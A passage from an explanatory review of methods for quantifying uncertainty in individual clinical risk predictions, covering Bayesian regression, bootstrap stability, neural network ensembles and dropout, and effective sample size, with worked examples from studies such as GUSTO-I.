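| Bayesian ridge, normal approximation | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.019 to 0.099 |
| Bayesian ridge, full simulation | – | 0.042 | 0.015 to 0.086 |

An ordinary ridge regression gave Sam a risk of 0.050, more than 50% higher than the 0.032 from the unpenalised equation. Sam's estimated risk was below the sample average of 0.054, so stronger shrinkage raised it. All the intervals overlap almost completely, and the estimates from different priors differ little compared with the width of any one interval. The difference would still matter to a doctor who applied a threshold of 0.04 to the point estimate alone.

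The posterior mean is higher than the risk from the equation because Sam's distribution has a long upper tail. For any patient whose LP has a normal distribution, averaging the risks moves the estimate towards 0.5. A close approximation, where σ² is the variance of LP, is

posterior mean ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−k × LP)), with k = 1 / √(1 + πσ²/8)

The more uncertain the LP, the smaller k becomes and the further the estimate moves. In repeated samples of 250 GUSTO-I patients, with the Jeffreys prior and a risk threshold of 2%, this averaging improved net benefit as much as increasing the sample to about 327 patients would have. In purely synthetic data, however, the posterior mean did slightly worse than the equation at the highest of three thresholds.

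In the synthetic data, Sadatsafavi and Riley could also check whether the 95% credible intervals contained the target value, which was the best risk estimate that the chosen equation could give. On average, the intervals contained it for 92% to 96% of people, even with only 2.5 events per predictor. In many of the simulations, the equation lacked some of the real predictors or included useless ones, so good coverage of this target is not evidence that the intervals contain a person's risk given every relevant characteristic. Coverage also varied between training samples, most of all for the approximate Bayesian ridge.

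### Emergency care after chemotherapy

In *A Bayesian approach to predictive uncertainty in chemotherapy patients*, Fanconi, de Hond and colleagues (2023) used the method with a much larger set of predictors. They studied 8,439 adults who started chemotherapy at a cancer centre, 1,306 of whom (15.5%) needed an emergency visit or hospital admission within 30 days. They trained models with 760 variables on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest.

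Their preferred model used a horseshoe prior, which concentrates most of its probability near zero but has long tails. This prior shrinks most weights to almost zero and leaves a few large ones nearly unchanged. The model's c-statistic was 0.807, compared with 0.806 for an ordinary lasso, so it provided uncertainty distributions without ranking patients any less accurately.

Fanconi and colleagues set the risk threshold at 16%, close to the event rate. For 46% of the test patients, the 95% credible interval included the threshold. The researchers suggest that doctors should review these patients individually, while a computer could sort the others automatically. The proportion needing review depends heavily on the width of the interval and the choice of threshold. With a range of one standard deviation either side of the estimate, 28% of patients could not be classified. With the same range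 and a threshold of 50%, the proportion was only 7%. When the threshold is near the average risk, many patients have estimates close to it.

The study reports the standard deviation of each patient's distribution. The median was 6.5 percentage points for Black patients, 4.6 for Asian patients and 3.9 for White patients. A 95% interval is roughly four times as wide as the standard deviation, so these medians correspond to intervals about 25, 18 and 15 points wide.

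Fanconi and colleagues suggest that Black patients may have wider distributions because there were only 233 of them in the whole dataset. Their higher event rate probably contributes too. About 22% of Black patients had an event, compared with 14% of White patients. By the p(1 − p) rule, that difference alone would widen the distributions by about 40%, and the observed gap was 67%. The results for stage IV cancer fit this explanation, since these patients were the largest stage group, with 2,318 people, but had an event rate of 21% and a median standard deviation of 5.7 points. A larger sample would narrow everyone's intervals, but some of the gap between groups would probably remain.

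The results also depended on the prior and the computing method. A Laplace prior, the Bayesian counterpart of the lasso penalty, lowered the c-statistic to 0.77 and gave wider distributions for the three patients whose results the researchers plotted. When they replaced the simulation with a faster approximation, the model often overestimated risk, and individual patients' distributions had much of their probability near 0 or 1. The training set had more than 6,700 patients but only about 1.4 events per variable, too few to keep the prior from affecting the results. The patients' true risks are unknown, so there is no direct way to tell which intervals were right. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty about missing vital signs, which the researchers filled in with averages.

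### Newer clinical examples

A Bayesian model can also handle predictor selection more carefully than a refit after the lasso. In *Comparing conventional and Bayesian workflows for clinical outcome prediction modelling*, Sullivan, Barker and colleagues (2025) predicted death or transfer to intensive care in hospital patients with COVID-19. They first fitted a model with all the usable blood tests and a horseshoe prior. They then used projective prediction to find a smaller model whose predictions stayed close to those of the full one. The smaller model's weights are derived from the full posterior, so it keeps uncertainty that a fresh fit to the selected predictors would lose. They still chose the number of predictors by inspecting c-statistics, so some selection uncertainty remains.

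The final model used age and four blood tests. It was trained on 534 patients and tested on 222 from a hospital in another county, where it had a c-statistic of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary regression with all the tests. Its calibration there was poor, with a slope of 0.19. A difference of 1 between two patients' linear predictors corresponded to a real difference of only about 0.19, so high estimates were far too high and low ones far too low.

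*Mortality prediction with adjuvant tamoxifen in breast cancer* reports a milder version of the same problem. Its Bayesian logistic regression gave patients in the test group intervals 0.23 wide on average, and its calibration slope was 0.47, which means its estimates were too extreme. A credible interval describes uncertainty about the weights, given the training data and the prior, and does not correct for this error.

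## The bootstrap and neural network ensembles

No simple formula gives the uncertainty of a random forest's or neural network's estimates, and the formula for regression becomes unreliable when developers use penalties or select predictors. In the bootstrap, developers instead draw many new samples from the training data, rebuild the model on each one, and see how much a patient's estimate changes. The method assumes that the new samples differ from the original data in roughly the way that the original data differ from the population.

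As Riley and Collins recount, Altman and Andersen applied the bootstrap to individual risks as early as 1989. They used a Cox model with predictor selection, and the bootstrap intervals were much wider than intervals calculated from the final equation alone.

### The algorithm

For a training sample of N patients, the procedure is:

1. Develop the model and record its estimate for each patient.
2. Draw N patients at random from the training sample, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
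3. Repeat every development step on the new sample, including filling in missing values, selecting predictors and tuning penalties or tree depth.
4. Save the resulting model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.
6. Apply all the saved models to the patient. Their estimates form the uncertainty distribution, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The minimum of 200 repeats comes from Riley and Collins, who often use 1,000. With 200, a second run could noticeably move the lower end of the interval, because it depends on the five lowest estimates, compared with the 25 lowest when there are 1,000 repeats.

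### Reading the results

A prediction instability plot shows each patient's original estimate on the horizontal axis and all the bootstrap estimates for that patient on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the points lie close to the diagonal. *Predicting 7-year-olds mental health in the perinatal period* gives an example. For a child with an estimated risk of 0.20, the middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates ran from 0.10 to 0.30. The study's threshold for high risk was 0.08, so the child counted as high-risk across the whole range.

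The mean absolute prediction error (MAPE) summarises the vertical spread for one patient. If p is the original estimate and p₁ to p_B are the estimates from B bootstrap models, then

MAPE = ( |p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p| ) / B

Suppose the original estimate is 0.12 and five bootstrap models give 0.07, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.21. The absolute differences from the original are 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and their mean, the MAPE, is 0.042. Despite its name, the MAPE measures distance from the original estimate, not from the true risk.

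The classification instability index is the share of bootstrap models that put the patient on the other side of the risk threshold from the original model. In this example, with a threshold of 0.10, only the estimate of 0.07 changes the classification, so the index is 0.2. A classification instability plot shows this index against the original estimate. High values are unavoidable close to the threshold but worrying far from it.

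*MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* reports these measures for a very small sample. The researchers used three features of MRI scans to predict whether a drug would work in 49 patients with acromegaly, a disease caused by too much growth hormone. The average MAPE over 1,000 bootstrap models was 0.176. On average, 26% of the bootstrap models classified a patient differently from the original model, and for six patients most of the models did. Even the feature selected most often appeared in only about half of the bootstrap models.

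### Large and small samples from GUSTO-I

Riley and colleagues compared two lasso regressions that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack from the same eight candidate predictors. They trained one on all 40,830 GUSTO-I patients and the other on a random 500, of whom 35 died. For one patient, the model trained on 500 patients estimated a risk of 0.24, and 10,000 bootstrap models gave a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.58.

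The same comparison with 500 bootstrap models gave these errors:

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average MAPE | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| Largest MAPE for any patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |

The average error of 0.023 is about a third of the average risk in these data, which is 0.07. The full dataset is 82 times as large as the small sample, so by the square root rule its error should be about nine times smaller, and it was about eight times smaller. With the full dataset, a patient with an estimate of 0.20 had bootstrap estimates between 0.15 and 0.25. With 500 patients, some people with the same estimate had a 15–20% chance that another model would put them below a threshold of 0.10.

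The bootstrap can also compare development methods. Riley and Collins tried several on 752 GUSTO-I patients, 53 of whom died:

| Development method | Average MAPE |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all weights shrunk by one factor, 7 predictors | 0.018 |
| Lasso, 7 predictors | 0.019 |
| Lasso, 7 predictors and 20 noise variables | 0.029 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty, 7 predictors and 20 noise variables | 0.038 |
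| Random forest, trees 3 questions deep | 0.019 |
| The same forest, with 300 patients set aside for recalibration | 0.045 |
| Random forest, no limit on tree depth (the software's default) | 0.047 |

Setting aside 300 patients to recalibrate the shallow forest more than doubled its instability, because fewer patients remained for growing the trees and 300 were too few to recalibrate precisely. A bootstrap that left out the random split would have missed this added instability. Choosing the tree settings from the data made the forest less stable than it was at either fixed depth, which a bootstrap with fixed settings would also have missed.

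### Where the bootstrap fails

Riley and Collins call the result a "stability interval" because "confidence interval" would imply that the true value probably lies inside it, and they do not think any fitted model is true. Models can agree closely and still be wrong, as happened with the shallow forests for pre-eclampsia. Riley and colleagues use the broader term "uncertainty interval", but warn that such an interval is unhelpful if the model is poorly calibrated.

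The bootstrap covers only the estimation uncertainty of one development procedure. All the models come from the same hospitals' data, so their spread does not measure uncertainty about other hospitals. The developers could include some model uncertainty by choosing a modelling method at random in step 3, but the interval would then depend on the methods they chose from.

Redrawing patients also cannot produce events that the original sample lacks. If none of the ten training patients with a rare condition died, none will die in any redrawn sample, so a flexible model may give such patients a risk near zero every time. But if their true risk were 25%, a group of ten would have no deaths about 6% of the time.

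Duplicate patients in a bootstrap sample can also distort the tuning of a penalty, because copies of one patient can end up in both the training data and the data used for checking. The check then favours models that fit individual patients too closely, so the bootstrap models may have weaker penalties than the original model.

The bootstrap's standard mathematical guarantees apply to estimates that change smoothly with the data, which lasso weights and decision tree splits do not. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction*, cite work showing that bootstrap standard errors are not valid for lasso weights whose true value is zero. The accuracy of bootstrap variances for a patient's risk also depends on the type of model.

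The bootstrap can take too long to be practical. If a neural network takes three hours to train, 200 repeats take 25 days on one machine. Some steps are also hard to automate, such as a statistician's choice of curve after looking at a graph.

### Simulating outcomes instead of redrawing patients

The parametric bootstrap keeps every patient in the sample and redraws only the outcomes. If the fitted model gives a training patient a risk of 0.2, that patient has the event in about a fifth of the simulated datasets. The developers then rebuild the model on each dataset as before.

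Simulating outcomes from the fitted equation avoids duplicates and can produce events in small groups. If the equation gives the ten patients with the rare condition a 10% risk of death each, at least one of them will die in most of the simulated datasets.

However, the parametric bootstrap simulates outcomes as if the fitted model were correct. If a regression equation has the wrong form, the simulated outcomes will follow that form, and the spread of the estimates may be wrong. Ordinary resampling keeps the real outcomes, so with a reasonably large sample it still measures the spread correctly, although the estimates remain biased. The parametric version is worst for models that fit the training data almost perfectly. If every training patient has an estimate near 0 or 1, the simulated outcomes will nearly repeat the real ones, and the estimates will hardly vary.

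*Model-based bootstrap inference for Cox models after Lasso selection* (2026) tested a parametric bootstrap for survival models. In many simulated settings, its intervals contained the true weights more often than intervals that ignored the selection of predictors. The size of the improvement depended on the weight, the sample size, the amount of censoring and the tuning method. The study assessed only intervals for the weights, so it does not establish how often intervals for a patient's risk would contain the true risk.

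Pavlou and colleagues examined individual risks by simulating 1,000 training samples based on data from 128 men with penile cancer, 25 of whom died within five years. They calculated 90% intervals for each man's risk and counted how often these contained the true value. For penalised regression, they describe a method that uses the bootstrap to estimate the variance of the weights.

With five events per predictor, coverage was poor for ordinary regression and generally better for penalised methods, but it varied with the patient's risk. Lasso intervals contained the true risk too often for low-risk patients, and ridge intervals too rarely for very high-risk patients, roughly the top 15%. A bootstrap variance does not correct for the penalty shrinking predictions towards the average. Coverage was worse for every method when there were fewer events.

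### Deep ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks

Several other methods produce a range of estimates from neural networks, and some of them are much cheaper than the bootstrap.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same patients with different random seeds. A patient's estimated risk is the average of the networks' estimates, and the spread of those estimates indicates the uncertainty. Ensembles are often small; *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain tumours, used five networks. Because every network learns from the same patients, the spread reflects the randomness in training but not the variation between samples of patients.

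Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique in which the computer switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. The Monte Carlo version also switches units off at random when the network estimates a patient's risk, and repeats the calculation many times. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) uses the average of the repeated estimates as the prediction and their variance as the epistemic uncertainty. For M estimated risks with average m, the variance is

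epistemic variance = ( (p₁ − m)² + (p₂ − m)² + … + (p_M − m)² ) / M

If five repeats give 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the average is 0.20, the variance is 0.005 and the standard deviation is about 0.07.

The Alzheimer's study suggests that a high value means the training data contain too few patients with a similar profile. But the spread also depends on the share of units switched off (the dropout rate), which the developers choose. *Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found in simulations that dropout intervals had the right coverage only at certain dropout rates.

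A Bayesian neural network has a prior for every weight, and the posterior is calculated as in Bayesian regression. Drawing sets of weights from the full posterior is slow for a large network. Variational inference is faster because it replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually one that treats the weights as independent. Both methods leave out uncertainty about the network's design and about other populations.

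*Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems* (Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues, 2023) tested all these methods on 100 simulated datasets with two predictors and known true probabilities. The networks were small, with two layers of ten units, and the bootstrap, deep ensemble and dropout each used 100 networks or repeats. The table shows how often the 90% intervals contained the true probability.

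| Method | What varies | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, full posterior | Weights | 91% | 0.22 |
| Bootstrap | Training sample | 84% | 0.25 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off | 67% | 0.15 |
| Bayesian network, variational inference | Weights | 59% | 0.38 |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights | 48% | 0.09 |

The deep ensemble took as much computing as the bootstrap, but its intervals missed the true probability about half the time because they were far too narrow. The variational intervals were the widest and still missed it in 41% of cases, so many of them must have been centered too far from it. Ries and colleagues think better software might improve the variational result. The average calibration error was 0.04 for every method except variational inference, so a calibration check would not have distinguished the deep ensemble from the full Bayesian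 network.

The bootstrap does not always estimate uncertainty well for neural networks. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) tested 80% intervals for continuous outcomes in simulations based on non-medical datasets. Deep ensemble intervals tended to be too narrow, dropout intervals were often far too narrow, and the coverage of ordinary bootstrap intervals varied widely. The paper's own method extends a deep ensemble by randomly varying the training outcomes, much as a parametric bootstrap does, and it usually improved on the plain ensemble.

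### How much a deep ensemble leaves out

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend deep ensembles by arguing that random steps in training cause most of the uncertainty. They redrew each training dataset several times and trained a group of networks with different seeds on every version. This let them separate the uncertainty due to the seeds from that due to the sample. Their measure of uncertainty is roughly proportional to the variance of the estimates.

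For 50,000 everyday photographs, the seeds accounted for about 90% of the total (the ratio of the sample's part to the seeds' part was 0.11). For 900 images of skin lesions, the seeds accounted for about 60% (a ratio of 0.66).

Small clinical datasets can give the opposite result. In Miller and Blume's simulation, the seeds account for only about 8% of the variance for the larger network with 500 patients, and about a third with 5,000. These are rough estimates, made by squaring the widths of the simulation's ranges.

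Jain and Bates suggest that developers may reduce uncertainty more by training more networks than by collecting more data. That may be good advice for large image collections but would be bad advice for a hospital with a few hundred patients and five predictors. Their mathematical result assumes that the network can represent the true risks and that only one set of weights does so, which they admit is doubtful for deep networks.

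### Clinical comparisons

With real patients, researchers can't check whether an interval contains the true risk, so they test whether uncertainty is higher in difficult cases. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) compared a deep ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout for classifying chest X-ray reports. The standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates was on average about 65% higher than dropout's. But dropout was better at identifying reports with conflicting labels, which the study treats as a sign of human uncertainty. The correlation between these conflicts and the spread of the estimates was about 0.16 for the ensemble and more than twice that for dropout. For total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, the correlation was about 0.55 for both methods.

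This result does not show that dropout is the better measure of epistemic uncertainty. Much of the disagreement about a vaguely worded report's label is aleatoric, because the report would still be vague if the network had learned from a million others. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty might not pick out such reports.

*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) used dropout in a network that detects eight findings on chest X-rays, trained on 137,593 images. When the researchers varied the size of the training set, the spread of the estimates tracked how well the network generalised. The spread also helped identify predictions that looked confident but were often wrong. Dropout can therefore help choose which images a radiologist should review, even if its intervals are too narrow to describe a patient's risk.

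### Making the estimates steadier

Averaging several models can steady a patient's estimate as well as measure its uncertainty. For an ensemble of M networks with different seeds, the variance of the average is

variance = sampling variance + seed variance / M

Training more networks doesn't change the first term. By a rough calculation from Miller and Blume's widths, averaging very many copies of the larger network would narrow the range only from 0.49 to about 0.47 with 500 patients, and from 0.15 to about 0.12 with 5,000.

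Bagging averages models trained on different bootstrap samples, which smooths out abrupt changes, such as when a predictor is included in the model from one sample but dropped from another. But it cannot remove sampling uncertainty. The random forest with unlimited depth in the GUSTO-I comparison averaged 100 trees and still had the highest MAPE in the table.

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, penalise instability during training instead. They first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples, and then train one final network to minimise

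prediction loss + λ × average of |log(bootstrap estimate) − log(final estimate)|

A larger λ pulls the final network's estimates closer to those of the bootstrap networks. The table shows the average distance between a patient's estimate and the median of the bootstrap estimates, with and without the penalty.

| Data | Ordinary network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 0.048 | 0.034 |
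| GUSTO-I (heart attack) | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill hospital patients) | 0.092 | 0.071 |

The c-statistic barely changed in any of the datasets. A bagged average of the 200 networks also ranked patients well and was even closer to the median, as expected, because both come from the same 200 estimates.

The penalised network has a similar advantage, since it is trained to stay close to the bootstrap estimates. A fairer test would repeat the whole procedure on separate samples of patients and measure how much each person's estimate changes. The ordinary network in GUSTO-I also seems to have been unusual. Its estimate differed significantly from the bootstrap median at the 5% level for 87% of patients, compared with 6% in the simulated data. Something other than ordinary sampling variation probably caused this difference, which would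 exaggerate the benefit of the penalty. The c-statistic would not reveal any loss of calibration.

Matijevic and Yau prefer the penalty to bagging because it produces a single network, which is easier to explain. In the Framingham data, systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the most important predictors in some of the bagged networks and ranked near the bottom in others. As Riley and Collins point out, models with different predictors can still give similar risks when the predictors are closely correlated. The disagreement between networks is therefore more of a problem for explaining the model than for estimating risk.

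Both methods require about 200 extra training runs, although 20 bootstrap networks were enough for the penalty to have some effect. Neither method directly provides an interval for the steadier estimate. The spread among bagged networks shows how much a single network varies, and their average usually varies less. To measure that smaller variation with the ordinary bootstrap, the developers would have to redraw the sample and rebuild the whole ensemble repeatedly, which means training 40,000 networks for 200 repeats with 200 networks per ensemble.

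## Effective sample size for one patient's prediction

A standard error or an interval can be hard to relate to the size of a study. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) proposed expressing the same uncertainty as a number of similar patients. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. If a doctor without a model had followed 100 patients just like this one and counted the events, the observed event rate would also have a standard error of 4 points, because √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04. The patient's effective sample size is therefore 100.

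In general, the event rate among N patients who all have a true risk of p has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's estimate, written p̂, and solving for N gives

effective sample size = p(1 − p) / Var(p̂)

The numerator is the aleatoric variance of the patient's outcome, and the denominator is the variance due to estimation uncertainty. In practice, developers use the model's estimate in place of p.

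In logistic regression, by the p(1 − p) rule, Var(p̂) is roughly [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of LP, and the formula becomes

effective sample size ≈ 1 / [p(1 − p) × variance of LP]

### Foot ulcers and head injuries

For the foot ulcer model with 453 training patients, the variances of LP follow from the covariance matrix given earlier.

| Signs | Risk | Variance of LP | Effective sample size | Training patients with the same signs |
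|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0.131 | 360 | 255 |
| Insensitive foot only | 0.063 | 0.176 | 96 | 52 |
| All three | 0.49 | 0.20 | 20 | 10 |

Each effective sample size is larger than the number of training patients with the same signs, because the model also uses data from patients who share only some of those signs.

The effective sample size can be roughly calculated from the published interval. Converting the limits of 0.28 and 0.70 back to linear predictors and dividing the difference by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.46. The resulting effective sample size is 19 instead of 20 because Riley and colleagues rounded the limits.

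The same method gives an effective sample size of about 77 for the 54-year-old with a head injury, whose CRASH risk was 0.59 with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The limits correspond to linear predictors of −0.09 and 0.81, so the standard error is 0.23, the variance is 0.0534, and the effective sample size is 1 / (0.242 × 0.0534). The trial had 10,008 patients, although each CRASH equation used data from only some of them.

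The typical effective sample size depends on how many weights the model has. In regression, a training patient's leverage measures how strongly their own outcome affects their own estimate, and it equals 1 divided by their effective sample size. The leverages of all training patients add up to the number of weights, including the constant. The harmonic mean of the effective sample sizes, an average that gives small values more influence, is therefore the number of patients divided by the number of weights. For the foot ulcer model, it is 453/4, or about 113.

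Thomassen and colleagues compared two published regression models on the 23,034 American patients in GUSTO-I. One model had 13 weights and the other had 29, so the harmonic mean of the patients' effective sample sizes is about 1,770 for the smaller model and 790 for the larger. Five patients had an effective sample size below 30 with the smaller model, and 16 did with the larger one.

### Values larger than the training sample

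An effective sample size can exceed the number of patients in the study. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 patients predicts a 0.1% risk for one patient, and the standard error of the linear predictor is 0.5. The effective sample size is then 1 / (0.001 × 0.25), or about 4,000.

The arithmetic is correct. Among 4,000 people with a risk of 0.1%, about four would have the event, and so few events give an imprecise estimate of the rate. The model's estimate is just as imprecise in relative terms, with an interval from 0.04% to 0.27%, but it is very precise in absolute terms, which is what the formula measures. As predictor values become more extreme, the variance of LP grows, but p(1 − p) eventually shrinks much faster, so the effective sample size rises without limit.

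This precision depends on the equation holding for people unlike most of the training patients. A model can give a very young patient a tiny risk of death by extending a line fitted mostly to older patients. If the relationship between age and risk is different at younger ages, the large effective sample size is misleading.

Multiplying the effective sample size by the risk gives an effective number of events, which is often more informative for low risks. The effective sample size is 360 for the patient with no signs of foot ulcer and 20 for the patient with all three signs, but their effective numbers of events are similar, at about 8 and 10.

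### Estimating it for machine learning models

In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) use the bootstrap to estimate Var(p̂) for tree-based models and neural networks. They propose that developers release the bootstrap models with the main model, because hospitals rarely have access to the training data. Hospitals can then calculate the variance for each new patient. With 200 bootstrap models, if a patient's true effective sample size is 100, the estimate can fall anywhere between about 83 and 123 by chance.

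The researchers tested the method in simulations. They fitted a model to GUSTO-I patients, treated its estimates as the true risks, and repeatedly simulated new outcomes from them. They refitted the model to each simulated dataset to get the true variance of every patient's estimate, and bootstrapped each dataset to get the estimated variance.

For logistic regression with all 23,034 American patients, the bootstrap and the formula were both right on average. A smaller experiment with 2,812 patients, 900 of whom had died, tested five types of model. Ordinary resampling of patients was accurate for logistic regression and for the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. It somewhat overstated the effective sample size for XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, greatly overstated it for random forests, and understated it for neural networks. The parametric bootstrap was more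 accurate overall.

But the test favoured the parametric version because each simulated dataset came from a fitted model of the same type as the one being tested, as the parametric bootstrap assumes. This assumption does not hold for real outcomes, which do not come from a random forest. The researchers also chose the tuning settings only once, so the simulations do not show how well either version captures uncertainty from tuning.

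### Five models with similar c-statistics

Thomassen and colleagues then trained all five types of model on the 23,034 American patients, using the same 15 candidate predictors. In 17,796 patients from other countries, logistic regression had a c-statistic of 0.83 and the other four had 0.82. All five were well calibrated, with slopes between 0.96 and 1.04. The table gives the effective sample sizes from the parametric bootstrap. Its last column converts each median into a standard error for a patient with a 7% risk, the average in GUSTO-I.

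| Model | Median | Range | Standard error at 7% risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 to 63,125 | 0.5 |
| Elastic net | 1,930 | 59 to 6,299 | 0.6 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 to 2,595 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 to 942 | 1.8 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 to 1,643 | 13 |

The random forest's value is hard to reconcile with its performance. The forest ranked new patients almost as well as the regression did, which it could hardly have done if its estimates typically had a standard error of 13 points around a risk of 7%. Errors that large would also have made its estimates far too extreme, but its calibration slope of 1.04 means they were slightly too moderate.

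The likely explanation is that the researchers calculated the effective sample sizes for the training patients themselves. Each tree in a random forest uses a bootstrap sample, so a training patient's own outcome enters about 63% of the trees. If every tree keeps splitting until the patient is alone in a final group, their outcome makes up about 63% of their estimate. The parametric bootstrap redraws that outcome every time. This alone gives the estimate a variance of 0.63² × p(1 − p), which limits the effective sample size to 1/0.63², or about 2.5. Even with an effective sample size of 4, the patient's own outcome could make up half of the estimate. This source of variance does not exist for a new patient, whose outcome is not in the training data.

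It may also explain why ordinary resampling, which never changes a patient's outcome, overstated the values for random forests in the simulations.

The forest's settings probably contributed, because they allow very small final groups. To save computing time, Thomassen and colleagues used the default settings of a program called ranger instead of tuning them. According to R Documentation's *Ranger*, the program does not limit tree depth by default. In forests that estimate probabilities, it stops splitting a group only when fewer than 10 patients remain, and in forests that classify patients, it can continue down to single patients.

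Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, plotted the risks that random forests estimate. In data on ovarian tumours, a regression's estimates changed smoothly with age and the blood marker CA125, whereas the forest's estimates peaked around individual training patients who had the outcome. The forest scored 0.97 at distinguishing five types of tumour in the training patients and 0.56 in the test patients, on an index where 0.2 is chance and 1 is perfect. The regression scored 0.52 in both. The peaks do little harm to the forest's ranking of new patients by risk, because few new patients fall exactly on one.

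They can still harm the patients who do. In the pre-eclampsia simulation described earlier, the models were applied to new women, whose outcomes were not in the training data. Converting the average interval widths at the average risk of 0.68 gives rough effective sample sizes. For the forest with trees 15 questions deep, the effective sample size was about 10 with 75 training women and 12 with 456. For plain logistic regression, it rose from about 8 to 54. Deep forests therefore seem to gain little from larger samples, even if the median of 4 exaggerates the problem. In simulations of random forests, Barreñada and colleagues found that a minimum group size of 20 generally gave better c-statistics in new patients than a minimum of 2, and they advise against fully grown trees for estimating risk.

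### Similar according to the model

"Similar" means having the same values of the predictors in the model. The 2023 paper illustrates this with 1,214 GUSTO-I patients, only 28 of whom arrived in shock. In a logistic regression with age and shock as predictors, those 28 had effective sample sizes between 22 and 56. When the model used only age, their effective sample sizes were much higher, because everyone of about the same age counted as similar. But shock greatly increases the risk of death, so the age-only model gave these patients worse estimates.

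A model with no predictors gives every patient the average risk, so its effective sample size is the whole training sample for everyone, even though it does not distinguish between patients. Penalties can also raise the effective sample size, though less dramatically, because they make estimates vary less and the measure does not count the bias they add. This may partly explain why the lowest effective sample size was 59 for the elastic net and 12 for the plain regression. Thomassen and colleagues doubt whether effective sample sizes can be compared between models.

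The 2025 paper suggests that a patient told that a risk is based on 55 people of similar age and with similar illnesses might ask, "but were any of them women?" If sex is not a predictor in the model, the effective sample size does not show this.

The measure also leaves out model and applicability uncertainty. In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, with 10,000 training patients, the 95% range was on average 0.04 wide from sampling alone and 0.39 wide from all sources. For a woman with a risk of 0.5 and these ranges, the effective sample size would be about 2,400 if we count only sampling uncertainty and about 25 if we count everything. An effective sample size of 25 is too low for a carefully developed model, but 2,400 is far too high if the woman is at a different hospital.

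Comparing effective sample sizes between populations can reveal combinations of predictor values that were rare in the development data. When Thomassen and colleagues applied the American GUSTO-I models to patients from other countries, the distribution of effective sample sizes barely changed for the model with 7 predictors, but low effective sample sizes became more common for the model with 15. This check would not detect a hospital where patients have similar predictor values but die more often.

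Survival models need a further step to deal with censored patients. *Effective Sample Size for the Kaplan-Meier Estimator* (Hackmann, Thomassen and colleagues) extends the measure to Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of a group still free of the event at each point in time.

### A minimum of 10

The 2023 paper suggests that developers could require a minimum effective sample size for every patient, but does not propose a number. In *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, Steyerberg (2026) raises whether to require more than 10 as a question for further research. The table shows the 95% intervals for different effective sample sizes, calculated with the logistic regression approximation.

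| Estimated risk | Effective sample size 10 | Effective sample size 100 | Effective sample size 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% to 63% | 0.5% to 7.6% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 10% | 1.4% to 47% | 5.5% to 18% | 8.3% to 12% |
| 50% | 22% to 78% | 40% to 60% | 47% to 53% |

Requiring an effective sample size of at least 10 would exclude only the least certain estimates. All the American GUSTO-I patients would meet this minimum with either regression model, but more than three quarters would fall below it with the random forest. For a patient with a 2% risk, an effective sample size of 10 gives an interval too wide to be useful for almost any decision. Requiring a minimum number of effective events instead would be stricter for low risks.

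No single minimum effective sample size can determine whether to act on an estimate or withhold it. For the foot ulcer model, the suggested threshold for preventive treatment is a risk of about 6%. The patient with all three signs has an effective sample size of only 20, but the whole interval is far above that threshold. The patient with only an insensitive foot has an effective sample size of 96, but the interval runs from 3% to 13%, so the risk could be on either side of the threshold.

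## What held-out data can show about a patient's risk

Researchers would have to know a patient's true risk to check whether the uncertainty interval contains it. Medical records show outcomes but not true risks, and a patient who died may have had a risk of 5% or 95%. The coverage figures in earlier sections therefore all came from simulations, in which researchers set the true risks.

If many people had exactly the same predictor values, their event rate would be a good estimate of their true risk. This works for the foot ulcer model, whose three yes-or-no predictors allow only eight combinations. Among 5,000 people with diabetes, about 105 would have all three signs, enough to estimate their event rate to within about 10 percentage points. But seven predictors with ten values each allow ten million combinations, so most patients would have no exact match. Researchers who test such a model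 on held-out patients, whose data the developers did not use for training, have to group people who are similar only in some respect.

### Calibration curves with confidence bands

The usual approach groups patients by their risk estimates. Researchers calculate an estimate for every held-out patient and fit a smooth curve relating the estimates to the observed outcomes. The 95% confidence band around this calibration curve shows how precisely the data determine the event rate among patients with each estimate.

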